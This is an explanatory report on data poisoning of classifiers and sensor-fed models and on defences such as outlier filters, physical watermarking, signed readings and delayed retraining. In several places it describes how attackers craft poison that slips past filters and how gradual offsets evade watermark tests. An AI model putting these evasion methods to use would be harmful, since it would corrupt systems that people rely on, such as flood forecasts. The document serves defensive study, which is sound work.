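Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, also tried to guarantee how well a filter protects a trained model, in their case a classifier that sorts examples into two classes. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds poisoned examples. The defender then removes outliers before training. Their sphere filter removes examples too far from the centre of their class. Their slab filter does the same, but measures distance only along the line between the two centres.

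Testing a filter against known attacks can't show that it will stop a new one. Steinhardt and colleagues instead calculated an upper limit on the damage from any attack. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the example that passes the filter and has the largest error under the current model, then adjusts the model to fit that example better. This process produces both the upper limit and an actual attack, made up of the examples it finds. When the damage from that attack is close to the limit, the defender knows the worst case nearly exactly.

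The filters first used the true class centres, which a real defender wouldn't know. On two image sets, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and one of dogs and fish, none of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits on the error were 7% and 10%, respectively. On IMDb film reviews, though, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Reviews have many thousands of mostly irrelevant features, which give an attacker plenty of room to craft poison that passes the filter.

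The filters did much worse when they had to estimate the centres from poisoned data. With 30% poison, the error on the handwritten digits reached 40%.

The certificate assumes that removing outliers from the clean data does no harm because they have little effect on the model. That may be true of an oddly written 7 in a set of handwritten digits, but it is false for a flood-forecasting model because its most useful training examples are outliers.

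A year later, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters: the slab filter, one like the sphere filter, and three based on nearest neighbours, on training loss and on departure from the main patterns in the data. Each filter discarded the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker could add 3% poison. The existing attacks they tried all failed against these filters.

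Koh and colleagues' new attacks searched for the most harmful examples that the filter's rules would allow. Placing poisoned examples close together gets them past a nearest-neighbour filter, as with the false tank levels described earlier, and also makes a model more likely to fit them. A few examples barely move the class centres, so against filters that measure distance from those centres, the attacks kept the poisoned examples within the permitted distance. Koh and colleagues proved that for common linear classifiers and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, two distinct poisoned examples, repeated as needed, can do as much harm as any larger number of distinct examples. The attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on a collection of Enron emails used to test spam filters, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews.

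Koh and colleagues observe that anomaly detectors are suited to errors that arise independently, as many natural faults do, whereas an attacker can coordinate every poisoned example. A filter could treat tight groups of unusual readings as suspect, but a storm also produces such groups.

### Why every defence needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, a planted trigger is just another feature of the data. They pasted hats onto some of the correctly labeled cat pictures in a training set. The trained model then tended to classify other pictures as cats when someone added a hat. They also found that a tennis ball worked as a trigger in unaltered data, because the model had learned to associate it with one class. A detector that flags hats would have no general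 basis for excluding other rare but natural features.

"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" identifies the assumptions behind existing defences, for example that poisoned examples form a separate group in the model's internal representations, or that the trigger is small. The paper's own method assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. In a weather record, the strongest feature might well be a real storm pattern.

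Some newer defences can certify that changing a fixed number of training examples won't alter a given prediction. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that these defences work well only if common features are enough for good accuracy, and that many important features appear in few examples. This problem seems hard to avoid. If no change to ten examples can alter a forecast, the forecast can't depend on a storm pattern that appears in only five.

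Pichler and colleagues proved a related limit on detection. Their detector must work against every possible backdoor, and it can assume only that clean and planted examples overlap by no more than a set amount. If examples can take infinitely many values, some combination of clean data and backdoor makes the detector no better than guessing, even if it knows the exact distribution of clean data.

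With finitely many values, a detector can succeed in principle but can require an impractical amount of data. For example, there are 10²⁴ possible windows of 12 readings if each reading has 100 possible values. If clean and planted windows may overlap by up to half, their formula requires about 900 billion training windows to reduce the detector's error rate to 10%. At one window a minute, collecting them would take about 1.7 million years.

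The theorem concerns independent examples and a detector that must handle every case, so it doesn't rule out a defense that succeeds against particular attacks, as SafeTime does against BackTime.

### Most flags can be false

Nearly all of a filter's flags can be false even if it catches most attacks and passes most genuine readings. Pichler and colleagues note that studies of backdoor defences rarely report how often the defence flags a clean model. For a sensor that reports every minute, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

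A sensor that reports once a minute produces 525,600 readings a year. If the filter flags 0.1% of honest readings, it raises about 526 false flags a year, or ten a week. If ten readings that year are attacks and the filter catches nine, then nine of about 535 flags are correct, or 1.7%. The table shows how this share depends on the false-flag rate.

| Honest readings flagged | False flags a year | Attacks caught | Share of flags that are attacks |
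|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,256 | 9 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 526 | 9 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 53 | 9 | 15% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 9 | 63% |

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common attacks are. If an attacker falsified 1% of the year's readings and the filter still caught 90% of them, about 4,730 of its 5,250 flags, or 90%, would be correct. With the same threshold, nearly all of its flags would be wrong in a year when attacks were much rarer.

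The assumption that the filter catches nine attacks in ten is optimistic, especially at the lowest false-flag rates, because an attacker who knows the threshold can keep the poisoned data below it. Koh and colleagues' attacks did this.

False flags are also spread unevenly through the year. A sensor that reads once a minute takes 360 readings during a six-hour storm. If the filter flagged them all, they would make up more than two thirds of the year's 526 false flags. The false-flag rate for a whole year can therefore be very low even if the filter rejects most of that year's only storm.

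### A threshold based on costs

Designers often choose thresholds without considering this. In *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) criticise anomaly-based defences for arbitrary thresholds. In *Classification Auto-Encoder based Detector against Diverse Data Poisoning Attacks*, Razmi and Xiong (2021) warn that a detector is very sensitive to the true number of poisoned examples if its threshold is based on a guess at that number, which is also a weakness of TRIM.

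A better starting point is the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a reading is false, given its score. Discarding it is the better choice if

p × cost of accepting a false reading > (1 − p) × cost of discarding a true one,

which is the same as

p > cost of discarding / (cost of accepting + cost of discarding).

Suppose 1 in 1,000 readings is false, and the filter again catches 90% of false readings and flags 0.1% of true ones. A flagged reading then has a 47% chance of being false. The table applies the rule to two systems that receive such a flag. The losses are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

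| | Flood forecaster, high river reading | Electricity billing system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of accepting a false reading | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of discarding a true reading | 50 | 1 |
| Discard if p is above | 98% | 5% |
| Expected cost of keeping the flagged reading | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Expected cost of discarding it | 26 | 0.5 |
| Better choice | Keep | Discard |

If the flood forecaster discards a true high reading, people may get a warning too late. If it accepts a false one, it might issue a needless alert, which staff can cancel after checking the river. The billing system can estimate a missing hour from the customer's usual consumption and correct the bill later, but accepting a false reading may cost the company money every month. The forecaster should therefore have a much higher threshold for discarding readings than the billing system, even if both use the same filter and face the same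 rate of attack.

One system may also need two thresholds. A false low reading during heavy rain could hide a flood, so the forecaster should be quicker to distrust unexpectedly low readings than unexpectedly high ones. The harm from an error can also differ between live use and training. A false alert ends within hours, but a false flood left in the training data can distort forecasts until someone retrains the model without it.

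The hardest part of the rule is estimating p. If there were only ten attacks a year, the flagged reading would have a 1.7% probability of being false, and even the billing system should keep it. The estimate also goes out of date once attackers adapt to the threshold.

In the two-river case, the score does not change p, because a reading of 3.0 m is equally common in both worlds. Only other evidence, such as a trusted second gauge, can change the designer's belief about which world is real.

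## Evidence from outside the readings

A trusted second gauge would show which of the two rivers really floods, but few networks have a spare gauge that an attacker can't reach. Operators can also check part of the data by hand, test whether the sensors respond to a secret signal, sign the readings, or wait before training on them. These measures address different problems, and some are no better than an ordinary filter at telling a storm from an attack.

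### A small set of checked data

People rarely have time to check a whole training set, but they may be able to check part of it. Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, built an outlier filter for classifiers on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Take a set of examples that people have checked, and split it by class.
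2. Score each checked example by its distance from the others, for instance from its fifth-nearest neighbour.
3. Set the threshold at a high percentile of these scores, such as the 99th.
4. Discard any new example that scores above the threshold for its class.

The filter learns only from the checked set, so poison in the new data can't move its threshold. Masking and gradual poisoning don't work here, because both depend on a filter that learns from the data it screens. Unlike TRIM, this filter also doesn't require the defender to guess the contamination rate.

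The table gives the classifier's error on spam emails and on handwritten 1s and 7s, with the threshold at the 99th percentile. LOF is the density-based detector from the water-treatment benchmark.

| Data and amount of poison | No filter | Fifth-nearest neighbour | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, no poison | 11.2% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Emails, 20% poison | 19.5% | 11.4% | 11.1% |
| Digits, no poison | 3.7% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
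| Digits, 20% poison | 39.1% | 7.0% | 7.9% |

The filter removed nearly all the damage and did little harm on clean data. But the attacker in these tests placed the poison wherever it did the most damage and made no effort to get past a filter, so most of it lay far from the genuine examples. Paudice and colleagues also tested an attacker who could only switch the labels of randomly chosen examples. With 20% poisoning of this kind, the error on the emails was 18.0% without the filter and 14.9% with it, so more than half the damage remained. A similar attack on sensor data might record an ordinary load against the wrong hour.

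The checked sets were also as large as the training sets they protected, with 200 emails in each for one task and 800 digits in each for the other. A defender with that much trusted data could train on it and ignore the rest. The method becomes useful when there is much more unchecked data than checked data, but these tests don't show how well it works in that case.

### A checked set with no flood in it

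Suppose a technician spends six weeks confirming 1,000 hourly readings from a river gauge, all between 1.8 and 2.2 m. A real flood then brings the river to 3.0 m. That is at least 0.8 m from every checked reading, while ordinary readings have five neighbours within a few centimetres. The filter discards the flood reading, as it would a fake one. Raising the percentile doesn't help, because every checked reading has a tiny score. If floods occur at random, once a year on average, a six-week check has about an 89% chance of including none.

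The technician could add readings from a past flood, confirmed by photographs or high-water marks, to the data the filter compares against. At least five of them would need to be near the flood level, because the filter measures the distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. It would then probably accept readings from a similar flood, but also false readings copied from the old record.

Concept drift makes a checked set out of date too, so somebody has to check a fresh one from time to time.

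### A secret signal in the controls

A plant operator can change the process and check whether the sensor readings respond. Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed this in 2009 as a defence against replay attacks, in which an attacker hides interference by playing back recorded readings. The abstract in CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar* compares such an attacker to intruders who play back recorded security video.

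Physical watermarking adds a small random signal to the control input. A controller that would otherwise heat a tank with 50 kW might use 50.4 kW, then 49.3, then 50.2. Only the control software has access to these random changes in advance. Live temperatures respond slightly to them, while recorded temperatures reflect the random changes from the day the attacker recorded them.

Liu, Mo and Johansson, in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, set out the mathematics for a linear plant:

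x_(k+1) = A x_k + B u_k + w_k, and y_k = C x_k + v_k.

Here x is the state of the plant, u the control input, y the readings, and w and v random noise. The controller sends u = u* + Δu, where u* is the input it would otherwise have chosen and Δu is the watermark, with mean zero and covariance Q. A Kalman filter predicts each reading, taking the watermark into account. For a chi-squared test on m sensors over T steps, with P as the normal covariance of the residuals, the average total is

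- mT for live readings, and
- mT + 2T tr(CᵀP⁻¹CU) for replayed readings.

The matrix U describes how strongly past watermarks affect the predictions, and it grows in proportion to Q. Without a watermark, U is zero. In many plants the test then raises alarms during a replay no more often than it does in normal operation. (In some plants the predictions diverge from the recording by themselves, and the ordinary test catches the replay.)

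The watermark makes control worse because the input is no longer the best one. The controller's cost, a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared control effort, rises by

tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q],

where V is the weight on control effort and S comes from the controller's design and measures the future cost of a deviation.

### The price of detection

A plant with one sensor shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose the level in a tank changes at each step by the control input plus noise with variance 1, the sensor's noise also has variance 1, and the controller weights deviations and effort equally. The formulas give these results. The last column shows how many readings it takes for the average excess in the test total to reach three standard deviations of its normal variation.

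| Watermark variance | Rise in control cost | Average squared residual under replay (normal: 1) | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | No detection |
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.08 | About 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.39 | About 120 |
| 1 | 117% | 1.78 | About 30 |

Doubling the watermark's variance doubles the loss in control performance and cuts the detection time to a quarter. An operator who can wait longer for detection can therefore use a weak watermark, but a replay that could wreck the plant within minutes requires a strong one. The tradeoff may be better in real plants than in this small example, because the designer of a plant with several inputs can put the watermark where it affects the sensors most and disturbs control least. *Toward AI-enhanced Design of Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sinopoli, 2021) shows a case in which this choice made the test score rise roughly ten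 times as much during an attack.

*A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems* (2017) compares watermarks that raise control cost by 15%, 45% and 95%. Sinopoli reports detection in 25 milliseconds for a chemical plant. The clearest recent figures come from *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026), in which an attacker replaces a robot's camera images with images from another run. With a watermark in the robot's movements, the detector caught 29 of 30 replays after a median delay of 1.23 seconds. Without it, the detector caught none. This is strong evidence that the watermark enabled detection, but 30 short runs give little indication of how many false alarms a plant would have in a year.

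### Telling a live sensor from a recording

A second test checks whether the residuals correlate with the watermark. They should not when the readings are live, because the prediction already includes the watermark's effect. During a replay, the readings lack the expected response to the watermark, so the residuals correlate with it, as *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains.

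This test can separate some cases that look alike to an ordinary filter. In the simulations in *A Bernoulli-Gaussian Physical Watermark for Detecting Integrity Attacks in Control Systems*, a sensor fault set off the chi-squared test but not the correlation test, because the readings still contained the watermark. The same should hold for a genuine rare event. If muddy river water clogs a plant's filters, the residuals become large, but the sensors still respond to the watermark, so the operator knows that the strange readings aren't a recording.

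The readings could still be false, however. An attacker who adds a slowly growing offset to the live signal leaves the watermark in place, just as a faulty sensor does. The correlation test would probably miss the gradual poisoning that worked on the water-treatment data. The test can also raise a false alarm after a legitimate change. If a new pump responds more strongly to the same command, the model will predict too small a response, and the residuals will correlate with the watermark until someone updates the model.

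Sinopoli notes that the whole control input must stay secret, since anyone who can see it and has a model of the plant can calculate convincing readings. An attacker with such a model may also be able to subtract the effect of their own interference from the true readings, leaving the watermark's effect in place. One defence is to keep changing part of the system's dynamics so that the attacker's model goes out of date, but this also reduces performance somewhat.

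Most designs also require the defender to have an accurate model, but one method that Liu, Mo and Johansson describe learns the model as it runs. Newer work covers more kinds of equipment, including machine tools in *DynaMark* (2025) and nonlinear plants in *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026).

A weather service has no control input, so it can't warm the air over Charles de Gaulle by 0.1°C at a secret moment and check whether the thermometer responds. It could put a tiny heater beside the thermometer and switch it on at random times, which would expose a replayed record. But this wouldn't expose someone warming the thermometer with a hair dryer, because the thermometer would still respond to the heater and pass the test. A river gauge just below a dam is an intermediate case, because the dam's operator could vary the releases a little.

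### Signed readings

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed exactly this data. If a thermometer signs every reading together with the time and a running number, later changing a reading from 14.5 to 14.6 makes the signature invalid. Repeating or removing a reading leaves a duplicate or a gap in the numbering.

*AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency issued in May 2025 with five partner agencies from four countries, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who revises it sign the revision. It also recommends keeping a signed record of changes that people can add to but not delete from. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, it advises the operator to stop the run and look for changes.

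A valid signature from the thermometer that reported 22.0°C between readings of about 14.5°C would rule out two of the four explanations, an edited database and an altered signal, as long as the key is still secret. A low battery or a gust of warm air could still explain the reading. A heater held near the sensor could too, because the thermometer would correctly sign the temperature of the heated air. Its signatures would also stay valid if someone moved it from a lawn to the edge of a runway. The NSA and its partners similarly say that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, don't by themselves allow a user to determine whether the content is "true".

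Signatures have the same limit when there is no attacker. The Antarctic station's pressure readings were 18 hPa off, but signatures on them would all have been valid. Signed records of the station's details might still have helped by showing who entered its altitude and when.

Signatures have an advantage over outlier filters because they don't depend on the value of a reading. Readings from a record storm pass the check as easily as those from a calm day, so the check adds no false flags in extreme weather. However, signing requires suitable equipment and protection for the keys. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) notes that many industrial sites rely on older equipment without standardised data formats, and such equipment often can't sign its readings.

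### Quarantine and delayed retraining

When a filter flags a reading, the operator can leave it out of training for now and keep the original with a note of the reason, much as NASA did with its ozone readings. This needs little storage, since a year of one-minute readings from one sensor takes up about 4 megabytes at eight bytes a reading.

Waiting before retraining gives other evidence time to arrive. A model retrained on the night of 6 April 2026 would have learned from the first suspicious peak at Charles de Gaulle. If its operators had held new data back for a month, they could have left out both peaks, because by then Météo-France had inspected the station and filed its complaint.

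The NSA and its partners recommend a delay of this kind for data from the web. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so an attacker can insert false edits just before one and have them copied before anyone corrects them. One estimate the agencies cite is that an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. A plant that retrains every Sunday at midnight has a similar weakness. The agencies advise freezing edits until people have reviewed them, or taking the snapshots in random order, so that an attacker must control the data for longer. They add that the delay works only if the reviewers can recognise a malicious edit, and that subtle edits are harder to catch.

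Holding back new data before retraining can cause false alarms when the process is really changing. In the water-treatment example, the clogging filter raises the pressure by 0.05 a week, and the detector's threshold is 0.2. With weekly retraining and no delay, the model is at most one week, or 0.05, behind. If the operator holds the data for four weeks, the model is up to five weeks behind, so the residual reaches 0.25 and the detector flags genuine readings. A two-week delay keeps the residual to at most 0.15. The longest useful delay therefore depends on how fast the process changes.

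The case for delay rests mainly on such reasoning, with little measurement of how much poisoning it prevents in sensor data.

### Training with and without the suspect data

An operator can also train one model with the quarantined data and one without it, then compare them. Paudice and colleagues describe an early version of this method, by Nelson and co-authors, for spam filters. It measures how each training example affects accuracy and discards harmful ones. It worked against some attacks, but retraining for every example takes a great deal of computing. Because sensor data arrives in order, an operator could test a whole day or week at a time, which takes far fewer runs.

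The result depends on the data used for the comparison. Suppose the utility in the earlier ten-day example scores both models on trusted mild days. The model trained without the two cold days makes no errors, while the model trained with them is off by up to 2.6 GW. Because this trusted set also lacks the rare event, the comparison favours dropping the cold days, which is the wrong choice if their readings are true.

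The cases where the two models disagree are more informative. For the day at −8°C, their forecasts differ by 6.3 GW. This gap shows that the two cold readings strongly affect the forecast and are worth a call to the substation, though it doesn't show which model is right. If removing a flagged reading changes no important forecast, nobody needs to investigate it.

One person could check the ten false flags a week from the one-minute sensor discussed earlier, but a hundred such sensors would produce about a thousand. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Ranking flagged readings by their effect on the forecast would use the staff's time better than ranking them by how unusual they are.

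### What official guidance asks for

In their May 2025 guidance, the NSA and its partners treat poisoning and drift as separate risks. To tell the two apart, they consider gradual changes more likely to be drift and abrupt, dramatic ones more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick, large effects.

This rule may be reasonable as a first guess about a careless attacker, but it works poorly for sensor data. The successful attacks on the water-treatment detectors moved the readings in small steps, and an operator who followed the rule would have taken them for drift. The cold morning at Spearfish turned warm in two minutes with no attacker involved. The rule also conflicts with one of the guidance's own examples of drift, a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, because the switch would raise every recorded distance by 61% at once.

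The guidance has no separate category for genuine rare events, and some of its advice would remove or dilute the records of them. The agencies tell developers to use anomaly detection to "identify and remove malicious or suspicious data points before training", and tell organisations not to store suspicious data. If NASA had followed that advice in 1983, it would have deleted the evidence of the ozone hole. The agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, but if the added data came from ordinary days, it would outnumber the records of storms too. However, they also want training data to be representative, and in a passage on web data they allow curators to flag altered material for review instead of removing it. Operators of sensor networks would do better to flag all suspicious readings for review in the same way.

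In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published guidance on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. They mention poisoning only briefly and offer no way to tell it from drift. They recommend safe operating limits that would reveal drift, harmful changes to a model or a security problem, but they don't explain how an operator could tell which had occurred. They acknowledge that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in training data and that doing so requires the knowledge of experienced operators.

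Their practical advice is closer to what operators need in a genuine rare event. Operators should keep a record of a known good state, set limits beyond which the plant returns to conventional control, and keep a person involved in critical decisions. Operators should also train staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.
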